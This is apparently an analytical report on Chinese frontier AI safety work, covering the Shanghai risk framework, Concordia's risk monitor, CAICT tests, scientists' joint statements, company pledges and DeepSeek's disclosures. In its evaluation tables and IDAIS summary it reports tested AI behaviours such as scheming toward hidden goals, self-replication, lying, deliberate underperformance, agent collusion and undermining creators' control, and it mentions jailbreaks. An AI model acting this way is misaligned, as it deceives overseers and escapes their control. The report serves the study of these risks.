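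The reply is plausible for DeepMind but hard to test, because almost any good practice at a Western lab could count as indirect influence. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts safety staff at each organisation, but it relies on guesses about what fraction of staff worked on safety, and a headcount can't show where people learned their habits.

Written safety norms spread to more companies than safety staff did, so their effects can also be separated. In May 2024 Zhipu, Mistral, Meta and xAI all signed the Seoul commitments, which asked companies to publish frameworks much like Anthropic's. Meta and xAI, which draw on the Bay Area's supply of safety researchers, published theirs, but Zhipu and Mistral, which mostly do not, still had none in June 2026.

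## Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and safety work outsiders miss

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains its own models, wrote a frontier safety framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, eleven months before the *AI Safety Index* found none at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Work like this is the best support for the idea that foreigners overlook Chinese safety efforts. There is a lot of it, and it is growing fast. But companies do only a small part of it, and there is little public sign that it has ever delayed a release.

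### The Shanghai framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in July 2025, sorts dangers into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from many systems interacting and can't be judged from one model's abilities. The framework sets two boundaries for the gravest dangers. A red line is an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one.

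The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely but must keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, the developer must suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have the same basic parts.

Assessors place a model by looking at where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and what the model can do. For example, a model that can correct faulty laboratory procedures is more dangerous if anyone can run it unsupervised than if a hospital keeps it on a closed network.

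The laboratory tested 18 models in this way and published the results that month in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

| Risk area | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find a hidden "flag"; turning a software flaw into a working attack | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | A model that seems to follow its goal while developing AI but secretly pursues another | All below the yellow line |
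| Self-replication | An agent copying its weights and software to another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Fixing laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusals | Yellow not ruled out for most |
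| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud together | No zone given |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to have lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. These results cover models from mid-2025 and are now out of date. In February 2026 the laboratory issued version 1.5, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which added 17 harder scenarios to the cyberattack test and introduced a method for patching vulnerabilities automatically.

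A Western lab could have published much of this in a system card. The laboratory measured the models' general abilities partly with Inspect, a free tool from Britain's AI Security Institute. But a system card covers the developer's own model, while the Shanghai tests covered other developers' models. Ten of the 18 models came from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The tests left out the other seven main Chinese developers and InternLM, the laboratory's own family of models.

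All eight Chinese models had open weights, so their developers could no longer apply the controlled deployment that a yellow rating calls for. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a November 2026 companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. They point out that many procedures in version 2.0 assume a developer who can restrict access, watch how people use the model or withdraw it. They want developers of open-weight models to act before release, at lower levels of capability. They also add a fourth consideration, how well society could withstand the harm.

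The companion leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open weights increase that risk more than a closed release does. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, which makes it the clearest example of a Chinese developer helping to write this kind of document.

Foreign lists of safety frameworks leave out the Shanghai one. In late 2025, the list in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had no company from mainland China, though it included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so a developer didn't have to be Western to qualify. The Shanghai framework offers developers in general a way to manage risk, whereas a company policy commits the company to do something about its own models. That difference is a good reason to leave the framework out, though METR may simply have overlooked it.

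### Concordia's risk monitor

Since late 2025 Concordia has also run the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from fifteen developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

In each area, Concordia runs some benchmarks that test what a model can do, such as exploiting a software flaw or troubleshooting a biology protocol. Other benchmarks test how often it refuses harmful requests, how honest it is, and how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Concordia turns the results into a capability score and a safety score, then uses both to calculate a risk index, which is high for capable, poorly guarded models.

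The platform allows a partial test of the prediction that Chinese models would be about as well guarded as Western ones. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that they were not. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families had low risk in all four areas, and only they consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. Tencent's Hunyuan models had become much riskier in biology. But the weak models were not all Chinese, since xAI's Grok was getting worse on loss of control.

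Some of the Chinese results do look like the product of unpublished work. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the cyber, biological and chemical areas, while these companies published little about frontier safety. They had presumably trained their models to refuse more. But, as with the current-harms grades in the *AI Safety Index*, better refusals don't show that anyone checked the models for dangerous abilities.

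Later reports were more worrying. Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 19 July Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from new tests or scoring in version 2.0.

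These results are publicly available in English. However, the platform tests models after their developers have released them. A bad result can embarrass a company or prompt it to do better next time, but it can't keep dangerous weights off the internet.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, a group of prominent experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris, giving foreign governments a Chinese counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute to talk to. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) studies the association through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

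The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its contact address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its best-known members are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues describe three types of member, none of which is a commercial developer.

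Even the name can mislead foreigners. The English version lists safety first and calls the body an association, while the Chinese name means roughly "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". One member, a centre for industrial development with little previous connection to AI safety, may be there to promote growth.

As of mid-2025 the association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It didn't test models itself and showed few signs of planning to. Its leaders said they had the government's support. Singer and colleagues found this credible, although the exact relationship was unclear, and suspect that officials backed the association mostly to get a seat in international discussions. The arrangement also spared Beijing from choosing one institution to be in charge.

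Several members did test models separately, and some of their tests resembled foreign ones, such as checking whether a model would advise on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues, saw a division of labour by 2026, with Shanghai building the testing machinery and institutes in Beijing working out which risks to test for. He regards the network as a potential partner for foreign institutes.

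### Who writes the papers

Concordia has counted Chinese research papers on frontier safety for several years. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 a month over the six months before spring 2024. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the count was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. Monthly output therefore almost quadrupled in two years, though the later figures are for single months and may be unusually high or low. Over the same period, the number of research groups that Concordia considers important rose from 11 to 28.

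Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-authored roughly one paper in ten, is almost certainly among the other eight. That leaves at most seven groups, a quarter of the total, that could be at companies, and some of those are probably at state institutes. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks, is typical of the university and state share. Its 21 authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, its university and three Beijing organisations devoted to AI safety or long-term AI, and none lists an AI company as an affiliation.

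The count of groups may understate companies' safety work. A company engineer who improves a model's safeguards has less reason to write a paper than a professor, whose career depends on papers. The same is true in the West, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still publish safety research.

A lack of funding helps explain why so much of the work stays in universities. Nick Corvino, in an essay for ChinaTalk that EconoTimes cites, says independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Private firms that sell safety services depend on paying customers. Published figures on Chinese philanthropy are too broad to test Corvino's claim about funding, because they put the 14.6 billion yuan donated to scientific research in 2023 in a single category.

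### How work gets overlooked

Language is probably a smaller barrier for outsiders than news coverage that doesn't name the work. The Shanghai framework, the tests that followed it and *ForesightSafety Bench* are all available in English, and Triolo notes that leading Chinese universities publish internationally on alignment. State media coverage is often harder to follow. Wang and Gao (2026) wrote in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, a Chinese state television report, that experts at a safety forum in Shanghai on 19 July had released five major pieces of work, including technical tools and emergency plans for agents that escape control, but they didn't name any of the five. Concordia, which took part in the conference, published its own account of the forum in English three weeks later.

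Terminology is a bigger obstacle, because a reader who searches only for "catastrophic risk" could miss all of the following work. Someone looking for China's version of a responsible scaling policy would need to know that the Shanghai framework is also called "SafeWork-F1". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity" in its first safety benchmark in April 2024. A Western researcher would call the first of these power-seeking and treat both as part of loss of control. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* describes a later report on safety governance in which CAICT and its co-authors put failures of "value alignment" under "unknown risks".

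Even a specialist can miss CAICT's tests. Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, translates Chinese documents on AI and follows the institute closely. He noticed that its early 2025 update covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things, and concluded that the benchmark had shrunk. He later corrected himself after finding that he had overlooked detailed tests of how securely Chinese models write code. CAICT rated two of the 15 models in its July 2025 review as high-risk. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank, perhaps the same institute, found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

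Foreigners did miss something here, and most Chinese readers would too, because CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. For instance, it reported that attackers could raise one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful answers by 200%, but it said only that the model was released in 2025 and didn't name it. The developer may have fixed the flaw, but in the meantime customers couldn't know to avoid the model, and competitors couldn't check whether their own models had the same problem.

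Much of CAICT's testing falls outside frontier safety. In a test with Ant Group, a financial technology company, CAICT found that 6% of the written reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content-security risk. The finding is useful to a company worried about its filing, but it doesn't show whether R1 could help someone make a pathogen.

Tests inside companies are the hardest to see. Neither SemiAnalysis's count nor the thinly sourced 2025 story about DeepSeek's private testing shows how many there are. ByteDance, which like Tencent and Baidu had no model in the Shanghai tests, set up a safety department in 2026, according to AI Safety in China. The department is some evidence of safety work, but outsiders can't tell how it divides its time between catastrophic risk and content rules.

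### Whether any of it affects a release

The organisations behind the visible work have little power over the companies.

| Body | Type | Main safety work | Power over a company's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Framework, model tests, papers | No known legal right to see other companies' models early |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | Risk monitor, framework, commissioned tests | None |
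| CAICT | State research institute | Benchmarks, certificates | Companies choose to register |
| CnAISDA | Network of institutes | Diplomacy, advice to government | None |
| Universities | Mostly public | Most key research groups | None |

Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory's findings automatically influence whether regulators approve a model. The laboratory is also a developer and a commercial operation, so Alibaba or DeepSeek might hesitate to give a competitor an unreleased model. CAICT's 2026 tests took place in June and July, and companies that registered could earn a certificate. A firm that expects a poor result can stay away. In an interview summarised in ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has worked on China's AI rules, said the rules don't require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards. For frontier AI, they rely mostly on "the ethical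 conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

Western evaluators such as METR mostly can't block a release either. The important difference is that the leading Western companies let outside testers in and publish some of the findings, so a bad result has consequences for the company. DeepSeek did roughly this in 2026, when it commissioned the V4 Pro assessment from Concordia AI. Such arrangements are new in China and voluntary.

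The testers could gain power through WG9, the standards group that Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs. One of his deputies comes from CAICT, according to AI Safety in China. If the group wrote red and yellow lines into a standard that the regulator used at filing, work that companies can now ignore would determine which chatbots reach the public. But the new standard, like the current one, might not cover a company that only uploads weights.

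Work that outsiders miss therefore explains less of the gap than its volume suggests. It shows that Chinese institutions know how to test for catastrophic risks, so a shortage of local expertise is less likely to explain the companies' silence, but it doesn't show that the companies use that expertise. A paper from a Beijing university doesn't fill the gap at Alibaba, just as a paper from Berkeley doesn't fill it at xAI.

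Outsiders can check some of this themselves because most Chinese labs publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can measure a model's dangerous abilities and see how easily its safeguards can be removed, without asking the company. An American researcher can't do that with Claude. But outsiders can't learn from testing the finished model whether the developer ran its own tests before release, what it found, or whether anyone argued for a delay.

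Published accounts of Chinese safety work also depend heavily on Concordia. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework, runs the monitor, counts the papers and produces the English newsletter through which many foreigners follow the subject. It also works with some of the developers it rates, and has taken payment from one of them. It is open about those ties, and its findings on DeepSeek were unflattering, so there is no particular reason to distrust it. But if Concordia overestimated how much safety work goes on in China, few other organisations publish enough in English for a foreign reader to notice.

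## Chinese scientists' warnings, company promises and the argument from culture

Many of the Chinese scientists who work on dangerous AI have also warned in public that people could lose control of it. If the cultural explanation were right, Chinese scientists should worry about as little as Chinese companies do, so these warnings weaken it. They also make the companies' silence harder to understand, because Z.ai grew out of one of these scientists' universities and its founder has signed a similar warning.

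### Joint statements with Western scientists

Since 2023, senior scientists from China and the West have met five times for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a statement each time. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started the series with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Zhang was president of Baidu, a large Chinese internet company, until 2019.

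- In Oxford in 2023, the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from Russell's centre at Berkeley.
- In Beijing in 2024, they set red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators.
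- In Venice later that year, they said developers should have to demonstrate to their own governments that a system won't cross those lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* adds that they suggested closing markets to products that fall short of global standards.
- In Shanghai in July 2025, they said some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.
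- In London in April 2026, they expected people with little technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and thought biological misuse was not far behind.

Yao is a prominent scientist and China's only Turing Award winner. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a directory on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists him as a signatory of the first three statements. He also signed the Shanghai statement, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names him and Zhang among the London signatories.

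Some of the requests went far beyond what any Chinese company was doing. A third of Z.ai's research spending in 2026 would be about $211 million, more than eight times the $25 million Scott Alexander allowed for a large lab's dangerous-capability testing. OpenAI once promised one safety team a fifth of its computing power, which was still less than the scientists wanted.

Most people who attend such meetings already believe the danger is real, so the statements show that some of China's most eminent scientists are worried, but not how many of their colleagues are. Few people from companies have signed. One exception is Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, who signed in Shanghai alongside the former diplomat Fu Ying and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

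### Zeng Yi's editorial

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has gone further than most. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, chose its quotations to show that China would cooperate, but Zeng makes the same case to Chinese readers. In February 2026 he argued for safety before superintelligence in an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

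Two months later Zeng and three other scientists, including the Beijing laboratory chairman Huang Tiejun, wrote an editorial for *National Science Review*, *Towards China-initiated actions on AI safety and governance* (2026). They expect AGI within five to ten years. They note that Chinese companies concentrate on commercial applications while Silicon Valley races for AGI, but call the difference superficial because, they argue, AGI will enter every application once somebody builds it.

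Their argument starts from the failure of international talks. The United States and China don't trust each other to keep an agreement, and nobody could enforce one. They therefore want China to act first, as they say it did on carbon emissions, and to share its safety technology with everyone. Within China, they want expert committees to advise every level of government, regular national safety guidelines, and laws to enforce them. They call it "an illusion" that AI safety could depend solely on developers' self-control.

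The climate comparison makes China look better than it should, because Europe's emissions have been falling for decades and China's are still far larger. The editorial's remedies are also general. It calls on China's AI community to develop safeguards and emergency measures, but doesn't call on companies to publish safety frameworks or hold back a model that fails a test. It is written mainly for the government, and a manager at Alibaba could agree with all of it without changing the release date of any model.

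### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three other prominent scientists, mostly from their speeches and papers in Chinese.

Huang, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which built some of China's first large language models. In 2015 he wrote about machines that would surpass the human brain and improve themselves, and wondered whether people would meet "angels or devils". He signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. In 2024 he still expected AI to take about 20 years to match people at everything, so the date given in the editorial reflects either a change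 of mind or a compromise with his co-authors.

Zhou, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, is best known for his "AI-45° law", which holds that a model's safety should improve as fast as its capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He announced it soon after METR published a similar graph, which may have influenced him. Logogram praises his laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities but is less impressed by SafeWork-R1, a model the laboratory presents as safe by design, because its training looks much like other labs'.

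Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody can fully predict or explain what a neural network does. At the time, he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons and worried more about fraud with faked video. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

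Logogram finds all three broadly reasonable but sometimes vague, as if they had seldom had to defend their views against determined critics. Their sincerity is harder to judge, because Chinese academics avoid contradicting the Party in public, and some may talk about AI risk to look like farsighted members of a global elite. But the scientists gave most of the speeches in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and made no effort to publicise them abroad, so it is unlikely that they were trying to impress foreigners.

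### A review of 102 texts

SemiAnalysis also reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts. Frontier or loss-of-control risk appears in 86% of the texts by technical scientists, compared with 22% by legal scholars and 23% by officials. In 22 of the 42 technical texts (52%), the scientists would make further development conditional on safety.

The 52% figure is better evidence of the scientists' views, because a text can mention loss of control in passing and still recommend developing AI as fast as possible. The sample may exaggerate how worried scientists are, since those who write about the future of AI probably think about its dangers more than colleagues who write only about algorithms. A few prolific authors could also have written many of the texts.

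The difference between professions is too large for these problems alone to explain. Scientists were almost four times as likely as officials to mention the risk, although both grew up with the same schools, films and philosophy. This difference also helps to explain China's regulations, because lawyers and officials write them and are the experts who mention catastrophe least. Some of the legal scholars who have drafted a national AI law do include it, however.

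### What the companies promised

Companies have made promises of their own, in three rounds.

| Round | Chinese signatories | Promise on frontier risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | Set danger thresholds and say what happens if a model reaches them | No framework by June 2026 |
| China's AI industry alliance, December 2024 | 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent | Safety teams, tests, transparency and frontier-safety research, but no thresholds | Few published test results |
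| Update, July 2025 | 22 companies | Prevent risks "in frontier fields", which the text leaves undefined | Summaries of 43 common practices |

Sixteen companies from around the world signed in Seoul. The organisers had approached other Chinese developers, and Singer (2025) warns in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* against reading their absence as a lack of interest. Signatories were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so Z.ai was sixteen months late when the *AI Safety Index* reviewers looked for its framework in June 2026.

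Singer thinks the Seoul text inspired the December 2024 commitments, which resemble it closely and share some of its wording. The companies promised to attack their own models to find flaws and to be open about what the models can and cannot do. They also promised more than the Seoul signatories on data security and open-source safety, which suits companies that give their models away. The December commitments omit red lines, which are central to the Seoul text. Singer suggests that such limits looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown on them.

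He also offers an explanation for why so many companies signed a Chinese document when only one of them had signed a very similar foreign one. Governance ideas gain legitimacy in China if officials can trace them to Chinese roots, so Beijing often launches its own version before joining an international one. For example, it announced a global AI governance initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

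The 2025 update was a modest advance. According to Concordia AI, companies now promised to assess the abuse of AI in high-risk situations and to take part in international discussions, but the new text dropped an earlier reference to agents and robots. The five new signatories, Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, make phones, telecoms equipment and security software, and none is among the nine main developers. It is unclear whether DeepSeek took part. AI Frontiers reported that it was conspicuously absent, while Concordia counted five companies joining the original seventeen. Both could be right if DeepSeek, one of the seventeen, stayed on the list without renewing its promise.

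The domestic promises are hard to break because they are general. A company can keep its promise to have a safety team by appointing one, whatever the team works on. Concordia found the 43 published practices too generic to reveal what any single company does. Transparency is the easiest promise to check, and SemiAnalysis's count of releases suggests that companies have done little about it. That count begins in 2021, however, so it doesn't rule out improvement after December 2024.

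A vague pledge may still lead to binding rules later. Singer says the recommendations and pledge that the same industry alliance produced in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This hasn't happened with frontier risk so far, since the standard behind the regulator's filing process still omits it.

### Why the worry stops short of the companies

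Z.ai is the best place to look for the obstacle, because its leaders are concerned about AI risk. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists its founder, Tang Jie, among the first people to sign an appeal for international limits on AI. The company had also signed the Seoul commitments, yet in June 2026 it still had no thresholds of its own. Tang could sign an appeal for rules on everyone without putting Z.ai at a disadvantage, whereas a threshold for Z.ai alone might have delayed its next model while competitors released theirs.

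A leader's concern about AI doesn't by itself determine what an institute does. Zhou and Huang both lead state-backed laboratories and both warn about advanced AI. Zhou put money and staff into testing, and his laboratory has its own frontier framework. Huang once called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but Logogram found that his academy has not been a major producer of safety research. The head of an institute can direct its budget, but Yao, Zeng and Zhang Bo have no such power over Alibaba or DeepSeek. Western labs sometimes gave outsiders that kind of power, as OpenAI did when it put Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky on its board. No Chinese developer is known to have offered a safety scientist a comparable seat.

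Most of the scientists' advice goes to the state. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, on AI in April 2025. Three months later he said at a conference in Shanghai that AI which controls its own training could develop beyond what people can forecast or control. Whatever he told the Politburo, a warning of that kind changes a model only after officials accept it, a committee puts it into guidance, and the regulator starts checking for compliance. At every stage it competes with other priorities. SCSP judges that China's frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the bureaucracies for security and industry. In San Francisco, by contrast, some of the worried scientists founded an AI company themselves.

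Employees could press their companies on safety, and in the West they sometimes do. In July 2026, more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They warned that labs might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Foreign observers have reported nothing on that scale from the staff of Chinese labs.

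A DeepSeek researcher did write about his own worries that September, and his post went viral. Liu Shengyu writes kernels, the small programs that do a model's heaviest calculations on a chip, and he expected AI to match him at this within a year. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates his reasons for carrying on. Liu reasoned that other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed down or sabotaged the training, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He cut short one passage about society's future because he feared censors would block it.

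Liu's main fear was that a few companies would control the best AI and leave everyone else with much weaker models. He distrusted Anthropic in particular. He wanted the most advanced AI supplied to everybody, openly and cheaply, which is roughly DeepSeek's business model. To someone with Liu's priorities, withholding a model's weights looks like part of the danger. One employee can't represent a whole workforce, but the post shows that people can worry a great deal about AI and conclude that their company should release more of it.

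The threat of lawsuits might also make companies careful, and American developers already face it over users' deaths. Some Chinese legal scholars want rules on accountability for extreme risks. Until China adopts them, a Chinese developer that doesn't test its model for weapons knowledge risks little in court unless something goes wrong.

### Explanations from philosophy and experience

Some writers think the gap has a deeper cause in how Chinese people understand technology. In *What's left for us after AI?*, Bertrand (2026) argues that Westerners fear intelligent machines because they regard intelligence as the essence of being human, so a superior intelligence threatens what they are. He says Chinese thought never gave intelligence that central place. Confucian writers, for example, tend to find the essence of a person in moral relationships, while Daoists see people as one part of nature.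 The Straits Times mentions a similar idea, that Chinese culture treats AI as part of nature and lacks the West's apocalyptic view.

Another version of the argument relies on experience. Older Chinese people remember poverty, and within their lifetimes new technology arrived together with better food, housing and wages, so they might reasonably expect the next technology to help as well. Lin (2026), in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*, reports that people in China regard fear of losing control of AI as a purely American problem, and that Chinese developers dismiss American alarm as hypocrisy. The hypocrisy charge is that American companies warn about a technology while building it as fast as they can, which is a complaint about their conduct rather than a philosophical disagreement.

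Not all of Bertrand's examples suggest calm about AI. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that giving AI human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". He disagrees with Western labs about the remedy, but he clearly doesn't expect AI to be harmless. Philosophy this general is also compatible with almost any policy. The Daoist preference for not forcing things could be used to argue for leaving AI companies alone or for not building a superintelligence at all.

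Material circumstances explain some of the apparent cultural differences just as well. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to arrive slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect software to improve itself in a sudden burst. Qian notes that China has a strong robotics industry but too few chips, while America has plenty of chips but weaker robotics, so each side may be predicting the kind of AI it is best placed to build. Regardless of culture, a researcher who expects slow progress through robots would see less need for a plan against sudden loss of control.

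Chinese views of a global danger have also changed before. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers did not always take climate change seriously and reached a turning point in the late 2000s. He believes their concern is now sincere, because a country that cared only about energy security would burn its abundant coal. If he is right, an attitude that foreigners might have called cultural in 2005 had disappeared about a decade later. There are signs that views on AI are changing too. For example, in July 2026 Xi Jinping made his first known mention of losing control of AI, which DigiChina's *Forum* discusses.

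However, Chinese companies profited from the government's change of mind on climate because China became the world's largest maker of solar panels, batteries and electric cars, while safety tests have so far brought Chinese AI companies few customers. Chan's more useful lesson may be that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, which fits Singer's account of why companies signed the Chinese commitments.

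### What surveys measure

Opinion polls are the strongest quantitative evidence for the cultural explanation. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 32 countries whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. In a 2019 poll for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. About one in ten people in East Asia expected mostly harm, compared with nearly half in North America.

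The Chinese figure is probably somewhat too high. Ipsos cautions that the people it reaches in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and censorship limits what they read about its dangers. But these effects would have to be very large to remove the difference. If a quarter of the Chinese respondents who agreed had secretly disagreed, the share would fall to 62%, well above the American share.

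Confucian or Daoist thought is a poor explanation for the answers, though, because 80% of people in mostly Muslim Indonesia and 77% in mostly Buddhist Thailand also agreed with the Ipsos statement. China has more in common with them economically, since all three countries have become much richer within living memory. Agreement was only 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, which have been rich for generations. The poll therefore fits the argument from experience better.

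Enthusiasm for AI can also come from economic insecurity. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), a magazine feature, describes ten young professionals who met one evening in May in a living room on the edge of Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, to learn to build websites and apps with AI. The first lesson was how to get around OpenAI's block on users in China. Unemployment in their generation was 18.9%, and many people like them could barely pay the rent. They would very likely tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, because they were counting on it for a living.

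Neither poll asked about catastrophe. People can find AI useful and still fear losing control of it. Huang, for example, warns about superhuman AI but also hopes it will carry civilisation into space. Public opinion is also a weak guide to what companies publish. Americans were much more pessimistic than the Chinese in the Ipsos poll, yet the American company xAI still received an F in the *AI Safety Index*. At most, public optimism makes it easier for a Chinese company to say nothing about its testing, because few of its customers will ask.

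The cultural explanation can also do harm when people rely on it instead of reading what Chinese experts write. Logogram calls the assumption that China has no conversation about AI risk "quite silly", since Chinese researchers read the same science fiction and follow the same online arguments as their American colleagues. Yet Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence think tank, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" about the risks in China. He was more worried that the United States would move too slowly.

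## DeepSeek from R1 to its December 2026 risk policy

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published no safety results. In December 2026 it published a policy under which it may withhold a model's weights. Culture and some of the other supposed causes of Chinese labs' silence on safety don't change that fast, so the company's record over those two years helps distinguish between the explanations.

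### From R1 to V4

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights on 20 January 2025. A week later, its chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to the encyclopedia article *DeepSeek (chatbot)*. The paper released with the model covered training methods and benchmark scores, so anyone who downloaded R1 that month and wanted safety test results had to run the tests themselves.

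DeepSeek supplied some results eight months later, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. A news summary, Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*, calls this the company's first published safety evaluation. Its main finding was that R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when the company's own filters were running. Anyone using a downloaded copy does without those filters. (The safety section that Meinhardt and colleagues noticed in R1's report presumably dates from this version.)

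Peer review seems to have prompted these disclosures, as Nature's journalists reported at the time that DeepSeek had added detail on safety and training data in reply to the referees. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which records the company's disclosures up to December 2025, quotes the paper's supplement on training data, including its admission that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The safety tests measured how readily R1 gave harmful answers, which is close to what China's filing standard covers. They did not evaluate dangerous capabilities.

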